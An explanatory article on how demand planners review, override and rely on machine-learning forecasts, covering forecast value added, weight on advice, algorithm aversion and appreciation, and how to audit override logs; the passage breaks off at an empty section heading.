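# Human-in-the-loop forecast support systems: how planners use, override and trust machine-learning forecasts

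## What a forecast support system is and where people enter it

A forecast support system is software that produces forecasts, shows them to a person and records that person's changes. Retailers and manufacturers use these systems to estimate how much of each product customers will buy, often for thousands of products at a time. A demand planner reviews the model's forecasts and adjusts some of them before anyone acts on them. This division of work is long established, and *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the usual practice. Much of the research on these systems examines whether planners' changes improve the forecasts, and under what conditions.

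### One item through a week

An item is one product, or one product in one store, that the system forecasts separately. Companies call it a stock-keeping unit, or SKU. In an invented example, the item is a brand of iced tea in one supermarket. On Monday the system loads the item's past sales, its prices and its scheduled promotions, and the model estimates that the store will sell 80 bottles in the coming week. The model forecast is this estimate before anyone changes it.

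Some systems produce a whole distribution. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. If the 90% quantile for the iced tea is 105, the forecast probability of selling fewer than 105 bottles is 90%. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the 10% quantile is 58, then 58 to 105 is an 80% prediction interval.

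The planner opens the review screen on Tuesday. She knows the town is holding a street festival next to the store and that nobody has entered it in the calendar. This is private information, meaning something relevant that the planner knows but nobody has given the model. She raises the forecast by 15 bottles. Her change is an override, which research papers often call a judgmental adjustment. The result, 95, is the final forecast, the one the company acts on. Ordering software turns it into an order, the store sells 100 bottles, and that outcome becomes part of the sales history used for the next forecast.

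The system has to keep the 80 as well as the 95 so that people can judge the override afterwards. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, lists the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual value as the minimum record for each item and week. If software overwrites the statistical forecast with the final one, the two can no longer be compared. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, would also keep the data as they stood when the model ran, because a forecast issued on Monday could not have used a correction posted on Friday. They also separate sales from demand. If the shelf was empty on Thursday, a recorded zero does not show that customers wanted nothing, and a stock record alone does not show how many sales the store lost. *Phorecaster 365* is a blueprint for pharmaceutical forecasting by two industry authors, developed on synthetic data and without field results, but its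 distinctions apply equally to iced tea. In the example the store did not run out, so sales and demand are the same.

### Error, bias and forecast value added

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. For the iced tea the model's error is 80 − 100 = −20 bottles and the final forecast's error is 95 − 100 = −5. Forecast value added is the size of the model's error minus the size of the final forecast's error:

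|80 − 100| − |95 − 100| = 20 − 5 = 15 bottles.

It is positive, so the override helped.

Two other measures need more than one week of data. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, so it is positive when forecasts run too high. Suppose the planner, encouraged by her success, makes the same override a week later, when there is no festival and the store sells 70 bottles.

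| | Model forecast | Final forecast | Outcome | Model error | Final error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 95 | 100 | −20 | −5 | +15 |
| Week 2 | 80 | 95 | 70 | +10 | +25 | −15 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Bias | | | | −5 | +10 | |

Over the two weeks the overrides leave the mean absolute error at 15 bottles, yet they turn forecasts that ran slightly low into forecasts that run 10 bottles high. An auditor who looked only at the size of the errors would conclude that the planner had changed nothing. (Some authors subtract the forecast from the outcome instead, so it is worth checking which way round a paper has it before reading its bias figures.)

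Companies usually average the error over many items and express it as a percentage. In Gilliland's illustration, a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, has an average error of 50%, the statistical forecast 40%, and the final forecast, after overrides, 42%. The model reduces the error by 10 percentage points, and the overrides increase it by 2. He warns that such differences can be due to chance, which subtracting one average from another cannot rule out.

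None of this measures how far the planner relied on the model. To measure that, a researcher also needs to know what she would have estimated before seeing the forecast. Researchers can ask for this estimate in a laboratory experiment, but planners don't ordinarily record it at work. If she first estimated 110 bottles, then saw the model's forecast of 80 and settled on 95, she moved 15 of the 30 bottles toward the model. Her weight on advice, the share of the distance she moved, is 0.5. A high weight is not good in itself, because appropriate reliance means following the model where it is likely to be more accurate and overriding it where it is not. In this example, that means overriding the forecast in the week of the festival and keeping it the week after.

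### Forecasts and plans

A forecast is an estimate of what is likely to happen, and a plan is a decision about what to do. The iced tea order shows the difference. Suppose the store wants enough stock in nine weeks out of ten. The model's 90% quantile was 25 bottles above its forecast, and adding the same margin to the final forecast of 95 gives 120 bottles. The store has 30 on the shelf, so it needs 90 more. It orders 96 because the supplier sells only full cases of 12. The order is close to the forecast only by coincidence; with an empty shelf, the same forecast would have led to an order of 120. Kazemzadeh and Naderi name lead times, expiry dates and capacity among the other factors that affect the step from forecast to purchase.

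Planners often confuse the forecast with the plan. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, trace part of the confusion to the service level, a company's target probability of not running out of stock. The target belongs in the plan, but a target of 98.5% draws planners' attention to the upper end of the range of possible sales, and they raise their forecasts towards it. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, this happened even when participants were told to forecast the most likely demand and were rewarded for accuracy. The paper's own experiment had 313 participants in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. High targets inflated forecasts more during promotions, but whether the product was perishable made no clear difference. The second result is a little odd if planners are weighing costs, because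 surplus yoghurt is a costlier mistake than surplus soap. It fits better with the target influencing planners without their noticing, though a null result cannot settle the matter.

The damage comes from counting the same caution twice. If the planner enters 120 in the forecast field because she fears an empty shelf, the ordering software adds its own margin of 25 and the store stocks 145 bottles. Her number also counts as a poor forecast, with an error of +20, as large as the model's in the other direction, even though 120 bottles was a sensible amount to stock.

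### Three degrees of human involvement

People can also enter the process before the final review. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three degrees of involvement. Under automation, people configure and train the model, which then produces forecasts without them. Under adjustable automation, they intervene at the main steps of the forecasting process, and under augmentation they intervene at every step.

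The definitions are easier to grasp from the process that the researchers studied, in which a multinational supplier of consumer goods forecast demand from a large Chinese online retailer. It had six steps:

1. The system matched the retailer's product codes to the supplier's own.
2. It worked out how demand divided between items and distribution centres.
3. It turned those shares into a forecast for each item.
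4. It set the balance between the supplier's internal forecast and the retailer's.
5. It produced the adjusted forecast for the next 13 weeks.
6. Staff or software checked the result and released it to production and distribution.

Adjustable automation let forecasters into steps 2 and 4 only. At step 2, for instance, an expert could allow for a promotion in one region. Augmentation let them into all six. (In the field trial no single degree gave the smallest errors for every kind of product and horizon.)

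The iced tea override was a single change to a finished number, so it does not quite fit any of the three. It is closest to adjustable automation, but there the supplier's experts changed components of the forecast before a final number existed. Anyone auditing a system therefore has to find out where people can make changes and whether the software logs them there. A log of final overrides would miss an expert's change to a regional share at step 2, and the altered forecast would look like the model's own.

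At the automated end, the consultancy Gartner (2025) promotes "touchless forecasting", which does away with frequent manual input, and predicts that 70% of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting by 2030. A company can adopt AI-based forecasting and still keep its planners, and managers seem to want this. In a January 2026 survey of 514 retail, manufacturing and supply chain leaders, published by the planning software vendor RELEX, 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to finalise, and only 10% would trust AI to make supply chain decisions fully independently, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions*.

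### Why people stay in the process

The usual justification for adjusting a model's forecast is private information, meaning something the planner knows and the system does not. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, advise planners to adjust a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system does not, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's supply problems. What counts as private depends on the data the system receives. If somebody had entered the festival in the calendar and the model had learned from earlier festivals, the model's forecast might already have included the planner's 15 bottles.

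Some events are too rare for a model to estimate their effect. A planner can type "port closure" into a calendar, but the history may contain no earlier closure. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, see judgement as valuable when a disruptive change makes a model's fixed parameters obsolete. They also warn that people see patterns in noise, stay too close to whatever number is in front of them and give ranges that are too narrow. A planner facing her first port closure has few precedents too, but she can reason from what the port handles and which suppliers use it.

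Accountability is another reason for human review, and it has little to do with accuracy. *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments* (2022) points out that planners are responsible for the decisions based on a forecast, so they have to approach it critically. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, the model can produce a forecast but is not authorized to publish it, and the system keeps the original value with the size and direction of every adjustment. A company might want this check even if the overrides made its forecasts slightly worse.

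These reasons for having a planner do not explain everything planners do. Fildes and Goodwin note that people also adjust forecasts out of optimism or because the last one was badly wrong.

### How the models have changed

Older models extrapolate from past data. A moving average takes the mean of recent weeks, and exponential smoothing gives the latest weeks more weight. These methods typically treat each item separately, so the forecast for iced tea uses only the history of iced tea. Machine-learning systems can train one model across many items, so the forecast for a new flavour can include a summer peak learned from established ones. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022) reports that these global models gave the best results for products with smooth or erratic demand, provided the series were similar enough. According to the AI company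 Omdena, the M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales, showed the value of machine learning in retail.

Large companies now run such models and keep people involved. *Enterprise-Scale Machine Learning for Demand Forecasting* (Harshvardhan, Curtland and colleagues, 2025) describes how HP moved from simple statistical methods to LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. According to the practitioners' journal Foresight, HP's process covers 18,000 items in over 170 countries and combines the model's output with human insight. The same issue describes a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair that forecasts monthly demand for millions of products, too many for a team of planners to review individually.

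A newer algorithm does not guarantee a better forecast. In *A collaborative analytics framework for artificial intelligence-based demand forecasting in supply chains*, Weisz, Herold and colleagues (2026) compared three forecasts for 87 snack products: a traditional statistical one, a machine-learning model trained on the manufacturer's own shipments, and the same kind of model trained on shipments from the retailer's warehouses to its stores. Measured against the same record of demand, the model trained on the retailer's data had 21.2% less total absolute error than the one trained on the manufacturer's shipments. It also had less error than the traditional forecast, but that advantage was not statistically established. The study covered one manufacturer and one retailer in a three-month test, so it is thin evidence about algorithms in general, but it suggests that the choice of data can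 matter as much as the choice of method. Each new data feed also gives the model some information that only the planner used to have.

The latest step is the pretrained time-series model, such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM. Its developers train it on a large, mixed collection of series, so a company can apply it to its own items without training a model from scratch. The planner's role hardly changes, because this model's input also leaves out any festival that nobody has entered in the data.

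### How common overrides are

Overrides "remain very common", according to *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), but it is hard to give a single rate because the available figures measure different things. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2009 study of a pharmaceutical company that adjusted around 90% of its forecasts, and a 2023 synthesis of surveys in which around 40% of responses indicated the use of adjusted statistical forecasts. Neither figure estimates how often planners across industry change a forecast, since the first covers one firm and the second is a share of survey responses about working methods. In *Against Your Better Judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey of 149 forecasters, only 25% of forecasts relied on statistical methods alone. The other 75% is not an override rate either, because it can include forecasts that people made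 without any model.

Recent surveys provide better evidence on adoption. The share of companies using AI for predictive planning and forecasting rose from 11% to 27% within twelve months, according to the latest Planning Survey of 804 participants by the analyst firm BARC. The survey covers corporate planning in general, including budgets, and the adoption figure doesn't show how often companies override the forecasts.

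## How planners respond to a model's forecast

The number of overrides does not show how far planners rely on a model. A planner who leaves a forecast alone may trust it, or she may already have had the same number in mind. To tell these cases apart, researchers use the weight on advice, which also takes her first estimate into account:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first estimate) ÷ (model forecast − first estimate)

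Suppose a planner first estimates 100 units, sees a model forecast of 140 and settles on 110. She has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the forecast, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its forecast. The weight can also fall outside this range. If she had moved away from the model and settled on 90, it would be −0.25. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1 before averaging. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model forecast, and it is erratic when the two are close. With a first estimate of 139, for example, raising the final estimate from 139 to 140 changes the weight from 0 to 1.

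In earlier research that Logg and colleagues review, people typically move their estimates 30% to 35% of the way toward another person's advice. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate their own estimates and the adviser's are.

### How much weight a forecast deserves

Assume that the planner's first estimate and the model forecast are both unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero. Assume also that the errors are independent, so that the planner's error in a given week gives no clue to the model's. If she puts a weight of w on the model, the error of her final forecast is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the model's. The variance of an unbiased forecast's errors is their average square, and for the final forecast it equals

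(1 − w)² × human error variance + w² × model error variance.

This is smallest when w × model error variance equals (1 − w) × human error variance. Solving for w gives a benchmark for appropriate reliance:

w = human error variance ÷ (human error variance + model error variance)

Suppose the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 30 units and the model's 15. The variances are the squares of these, 900 and 225, so the best weight on the model's forecast is 900 ÷ 1,125 = 0.8. The planner who went from 100 to 110 should have gone to 132. At a weight of 0.8, the errors of her final forecasts would have a standard deviation of 13.4, a little better than the model's 15, even though her own errors are twice as large as the model's. At the 0.25 she actually used, the standard deviation is 22.8, and the company would do better to keep the model's forecast unchanged. At a weight of 0.6, her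 final forecasts would be as accurate as the model's.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. Planners and models usually work from the same sales history, and one misleading spike can pull both of them upwards. If the correlation between their errors is r, the best weight becomes

w = (human variance − r × product of the standard deviations) ÷ (human variance + model variance − 2r × product of the standard deviations).

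With r = 0.5, the numerator and the denominator are both 675, so the best weight on the model is 1 and the planner's estimate contributes nothing. If she still gives the model a weight of 0.8, the standard deviation of the final errors is 15.9, slightly worse than with the model alone.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists working with AI predictions. They concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) mathematically model this "correlation neglect" in a person who has private information and receives an AI recommendation. In their analysis, the benefit of the recommendation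 depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

Private information changes the benchmark from week to week. Suppose that in some weeks the planner knows of an event missing from the model's data, such as a festival or a road closure. These events raise sales about as often as they reduce them, so the model's errors still average zero, but the standard deviation of those errors is 60 in such weeks instead of 15. The standard deviation of the planner's errors stays at 30. The table gives the standard deviation of the final forecast's errors for different weights, assuming the planner's and the model's errors are independent.

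| Weight on the model | Ordinary week | Week with an event missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.2 | 24.2 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 33.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.4 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 60.0 |

The best weight is 0.8 in an ordinary week and 0.2 in a week with an event. If one week in ten has an event, these weights average 0.74. A planner who used 0.74 every week would be almost as accurate in ordinary weeks, but in weeks with events the standard deviation of her errors would be 45 instead of 27, and an auditor who checked only her average weight would not notice the problem.

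A planner can often do better than any weighted average. If she knows about a festival, for example, she also knows the likely direction of the model's error, so she can start from the model's forecast and add the extra sales she expects.

### After people see a model err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. In three of their five studies, participants predicted how successful real business students had been, as a percentile of their class. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same information, so participants had no private information to justify departing from its predictions.

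The first study had 361 participants. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out, another saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, and a third saw the results of both their own forecasts and the model's. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus paid one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct value. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

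In all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Yet the people forecasting the students' success made 15% to 29% more error than the model, and those forecasting air travel made 90% to 97% more. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. (Among only those who had seen the model win, the drop was not statistically significant in one of the four studies.)

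Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing human errors significantly reduced confidence in human forecasts in only one of the four studies. Participants were also too optimistic about both the model and themselves. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank about 17 correctly themselves. The model ranked 6 correctly, and people ranked about 2.

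The experiments show that people are less likely to choose a model after seeing it make errors. They do not show a general dislike of models, which is what "algorithm aversion" has since come to mean. In the larger airline study, among participants who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results and 55%, still a majority, chose it if they had.

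Participants also had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas planners can keep most of a forecast and change the rest. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, considers allowing such changes as a remedy.

### Identical advice under different labels

Logg and colleagues tested whether people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the man weighed 164. The researchers told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first estimate to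 the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people.

People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice in tasks where one might expect them to distrust a formula. When they forecast a song's place in the charts, the weight was 0.37 for the algorithm's advice and 0.21 for human advice. When they guessed how one stranger would rate another as a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

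People gave algorithmic advice too little weight even when they preferred it. In a further experiment, participants received advice from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. If everybody's errors are unbiased, independent and equally large, the benchmark weight for one other person's advice is 0.5. Averaging 314 estimates divides the error variance by 314, which raises the benchmark to 314 ÷ 315, or almost 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell further short of the benchmark with the algorithm.

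Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, had used much the same design and found the opposite. Their participants forecast stock prices. In the first study, two groups received the same point forecast and range, but one group believed the advice came from a human expert and the other believed it came from a statistical method. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, people gave the human input more weight.

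### Why the results conflict

Whether people have seen a model make mistakes accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between aversion and appreciation. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had seen no record of the algorithm's errors. Control groups in the 2015 studies had seen no errors either, and they preferred the model or were indifferent. Both sets of results are consistent with people being willing to use a model at first and becoming less willing after it errs. This does not explain every finding, however, since Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

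People's willingness to use a model's forecast also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants chose the model's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. This may also explain why the results of the stock price study differ from those of the later experiments, since an expert is a more impressive alternative than a fellow participant. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly, and the type of task and the ten years between the papers could matter too.

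Overconfidence can also lead planners to give the model a low weight, even when they don't dislike it. In the earlier example, a planner who believes her errors have a standard deviation of 10, when it is really 30, will calculate a weight of 100 ÷ 325, or about 0.31, even if she judges the model's accuracy perfectly. Agarwal and Moehring (2025), who studied fact-checking with AI predictions, attribute people's under-response to AI more to such overconfidence than to a lack of confidence in the AI. One of the 2015 studies gives this explanation some support. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, while their confidence in the model hardly changed.

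Most of these participants were students or online workers, whereas planners have professional experience. In the one comparison with professionals, Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 online participants. The tasks were the photograph and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave advice from any source less than the usual weight of 0.30. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. The accuracy result is less certain than the finding about weight because it is based on only three events.

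A planner who has worked with a model for a year is more like the experimental participants who rejected models than those who appreciated them. She has seen the model's errors, her alternative is her own judgement, and she considers herself an expert. She is therefore likely to give its forecasts little weight. That would be a mistake in the experiments, but it may be sensible at work because she sometimes has information the model lacks, which the laboratory tasks mostly left out.

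### The effect of the AI label

Companies now often present a new forecasting system as AI, and the label itself may change how planners treat it. McKinley, Brau, Aloysius and Rossiter Hofer (*Journal of Operations Management*, 2026) studied this using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. The retailer was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one, so the researchers could compare how its staff adjusted each model's forecasts.

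In the laboratory, labelling forecasts as AI did not by itself significantly change how much people adjusted them. Participants responded to how well the algorithm performed, and they made larger adjustments after poor performance when they believed the forecasts came from AI. The retailer's staff also reacted more strongly to poor performance from the AI system, but unlike the laboratory participants, they made significantly larger adjustments to AI forecasts overall.

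The field difference is harder to interpret. The researchers call this part a quasi-natural experiment, meaning that the comparison came from the retailer's own change of system. Staff saw a new label, but they also moved from a system whose weaknesses they knew to one they had yet to learn. Unfamiliarity alone could lead to larger overrides. The stronger reaction to poor performance is better supported, because it also appeared in the laboratory.

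McKinley and colleagues attribute this reaction to disappointed expectations. People expect more from AI because they associate it with large amounts of data and complex algorithms, so they react more strongly when it fails. This explanation fits the airline study, where participants had unrealistic hopes for the statistical model. It also suggests that if a company oversells a new system, planners may make larger overrides after the first bad forecasts.

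The planners lowered forecasts that ran too high, raised forecasts that ran too low, and made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. This is roughly how planners should act when they rely on a system appropriately, and not simple hostility to it. But a large adjustment in the right direction can still overshoot, so the size of the adjustments does not show whether they made the forecasts more accurate.

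### Stated trust and observed reliance

In surveys such as the RELEX one described earlier, people usually report whether they trust a system. Their answers are a poor guide to what they will do with a particular forecast.

Participants' choices did not always match their stated confidence in a model. In the 2015 studies, participants who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human ones, yet most bet on the human. Seeing the model perform made participants less likely to choose it, and lower confidence explained only part of this effect. In the later airline experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants on average rated the algorithm's estimate as more likely to be accurate than their own, but 34% of those offered the choice still picked their own.

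Observed reliance is more informative, but company records can mislead if they don't include planners' first estimates. In the iced tea example, the planner who first thought of 110 bottles overrode the forecast by 15, with a weight on advice of 0.5. A colleague who had 82 in mind, saw the model's 80 and still entered 82 would have overridden it by only 2, with a weight of 0. In the records, the planner who ignored the model looks like the one who relied on it more. Override size, the measure in the retailer's data, is therefore only a rough substitute for weight on advice.

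A company that wants to measure directly how planners respond to a model's forecast could ask them for their own estimates before they see it, on a small sample of items. This adds work, and stating an estimate first may make planners more attached to it.

### The same weight in every case

Over-reliance means giving a model more weight than its accuracy warrants. It attracts less attention than rejection, perhaps because a planner who accepts a poor forecast records no override. In the table above, full reliance raises the standard deviation only from 13.4 to 15 in an ordinary week, but from 26.8 to 60 in a week with an event missing from the data. Over-reliance can therefore do the most harm in the weeks for which the company keeps planners in the process.

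Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that the same people relied on an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. They asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Participants sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers suspected that people would average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight for every product whether or not they had such information. The results confirmed a bias towards this behaviour, which the researchers call naive advice weighting, and it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

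A planner who always gives the model the same weight can follow it too closely one week and too little the next. In an invented example, the model forecasts 100 units in each of two weeks, and the planner always enters the midpoint between the forecast and her own estimate, a weight on advice of 0.5. In the first week she knows of an event that will add 40 units, so she correctly estimates 140 but enters 120. She has followed the model too closely and is 20 units short. In the second week she has only a feeling that sales will reach 120, so she enters 110. Sales come to 100, so this time she has followed the model too little.

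This planner needs to ask what she knows that the model's data leave out. Simply trusting the model more would have helped her in the second week but hurt her in the first. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways of encouraging people to ask this question. Showing people which inputs the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%. In another experiment, participants were encouraged to depart from the algorithm only when they had private information, instead of averaging its predictions with their own, and error fell by 34%.

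The participants made predictions online about 20 products, so the percentages may not carry over to a planner who handles hundreds of items with a sales director looking on. A company could easily miss the habit itself. A planner who always settles halfway between her own forecast and the model's appears to be balancing the model against her experience, and her average weight on the model may be close to the benchmark.

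## What records of past overrides show

An auditor usually can't tell from an override log how much weight a planner gives to advice, but can check whether her changes made the forecasts more accurate. A single average over the whole log is of little use, because good and bad changes cancel out. In the field studies, whether a change helped depended heavily on its direction and size.

### How to audit a log

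Suppose the model forecasts 100 units and the planner raises this to 120. Whether she has helped depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Model error | Final error | Forecast value added | The planner's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | −30 | −10 | +20 | Right direction, too small |
| 115 | −15 | +5 | +10 | Right direction, a little too large |
| 105 | −5 | +15 | −10 | Right direction, far too large |
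| 90 | +10 | +30 | −20 | Wrong direction |

In general, let n be the change that would have made the forecast exactly right (the outcome minus the model forecast) and c the change the planner made. Then

forecast value added = |n| − |n − c|.

This is positive when c has the same sign as n and is less than twice its size. A change always helps if it goes in the right direction without overshooting, and always harms if it goes in the wrong direction. The gain or loss cannot exceed the size of the change, so moving a forecast by 2 units cannot improve or worsen it by more than 2.

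An audit applies this to every forecast in the log:

1. Match each forecast to its outcome, and set aside periods when the item ran out of stock.
2. Separate upward from downward changes, and keep the unchanged forecasts as a third group.
3. Divide each change by the model forecast to get its relative size, then split each direction at the median.
4. Split the changes again by the reason the planner gave.
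5. In each group, count the forecasts, work out the share that improved, and compare the mean absolute error and the bias before and after.

The share of overrides that improved the forecast and the change in average error can lead to different conclusions. If nine overrides each reduce the error by 1 unit and a tenth increases it by 30, 90% of them help but the total error rises by 21 units. The forecasts a planner left unchanged are also useful as a comparison. If the model was just as accurate on the forecasts she changed, she is not finding its mistakes.

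Splitting overrides by reason is the hardest step because the reasons are often missing. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record why they changed forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three of those four had software with a notes field, but the forecasters still could not explain their past changes from it. The evidence below therefore comes mostly from splits by direction and size.

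### Four companies with simple models

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. In three of the four companies, overrides improved accuracy on average. Larger overrides tended to improve it more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward overrides were much less likely to help than downward ones.

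Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper on the same companies, give the detail. The software used exponential smoothing or similarly simple methods, and a meeting of forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff agreed the final forecast. The three manufacturers changed 63%, 92% and 61% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the pooled rate is only 19%. (Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 article gives 75% for the same companies, which cannot be a share of all the forecasts.)

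The table divides the overrides by direction. Errors are percentages of the outcome, and the averages exclude the most extreme values. The bias figures have the opposite sign to the paper's.

| | Manufacturers, upward | Manufacturers, downward | Retailer, upward | Retailer, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of overrides | 4,013 | 3,392 | 3,049 | 2,409 |
| Average error, before → after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |
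| Median error, before → after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 25.0% → 20.9% |
| Median bias, before → after | −9.8% → +9.4% | +14.0% → −2.2% | 0.0% → +39.2% | +22.3% → −3.6% |
| Wrong direction, smaller half | 45% | 37% | 64% | 23% |
| Wrong direction, larger half | 26% | 21% | 39% | 18% |

The manufacturers' planners were right that the forecasts they raised were too low, typically 9.8% below the outcome. But they raised them about twice as far as needed, which is roughly the point at which an override stops helping. The median error fell slightly while the average rose by more than 10 points, so a minority of very bad increases caused most of the added error. When the same planners lowered forecasts, they removed nearly all the bias.

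The paper's categories give a rough estimate of the share of overrides that helped. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 33.6% were in the right direction but too small, so they must have helped. Another 32.0% overshot, but at least half of those still ended closer to the outcome than the model's forecast, so at least about half of all the upward changes helped. The same reasoning gives at least 59% for the manufacturers' downward changes and no more than a third for the retailer's upward ones.

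The retailer's upward changes appear very inaccurate, but Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting demand. Its downward changes cut the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%. This improved on a poor model, but the forecasts were still less accurate than simply repeating the last week's sales, which would have given an error of 24.5%.

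Fildes and Goodwin write that if the three manufacturers had banned upward changes, overrides would have improved the average percentage error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. This comparison needs care because the 3.6 is an average over all 7,405 changed forecasts, while the 20 matches the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than double what the companies achieved.

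Small changes were more often in the wrong direction, but the case against them is less clear than the summary of the 2009 paper suggests. The working paper also used held-out data to estimate what the forecast errors would have been if planners had not made the smaller half of their changes. Without the small downward changes, the average error would have risen from 29.8% to 36.0% at the manufacturers and from 23.6% to 27.0% at the retailer, since many of those changes were in the right direction but too small. Without the small upward changes, the manufacturers' median error would have fallen from 21.7% to 20.0%, but their average error would have risen.

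### A grocery retailer with machine learning

The simple models in those companies did not account for promotions, so planners had obvious information to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines planners who had less to add. It uses 30 million forecasts for 2019 from an AI provider and a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts and that only half of the changes improved them. On average, the changes did not improve accuracy.

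The researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify what predicted overrides and their quality. They then fitted a single decision tree to see how the predictors combined. Price, freshness and discounts were the strongest predictors of whether planners intervened. Planners paid more attention to expensive products, for instance, and intervened more.

In this study, large increases, such as doubling the forecast for a store on a given day, were more common than large decreases and often inaccurate. Large decreases were generally more accurate. The four companies showed the same asymmetry, but this study covered more than a million overrides and a far better model.

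Khosrowabadi says that planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts the system had already accounted for. Hoberg adds that knowledge the system lacks, such as a local event or a competitor's action, can raise the chance of a better forecast to more than 70%. The researchers' data covered products, weather and holidays, so the 70% figure is probably based on situations where planners were likely to have such knowledge rather than on reasons they recorded.

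### Six datasets under one method

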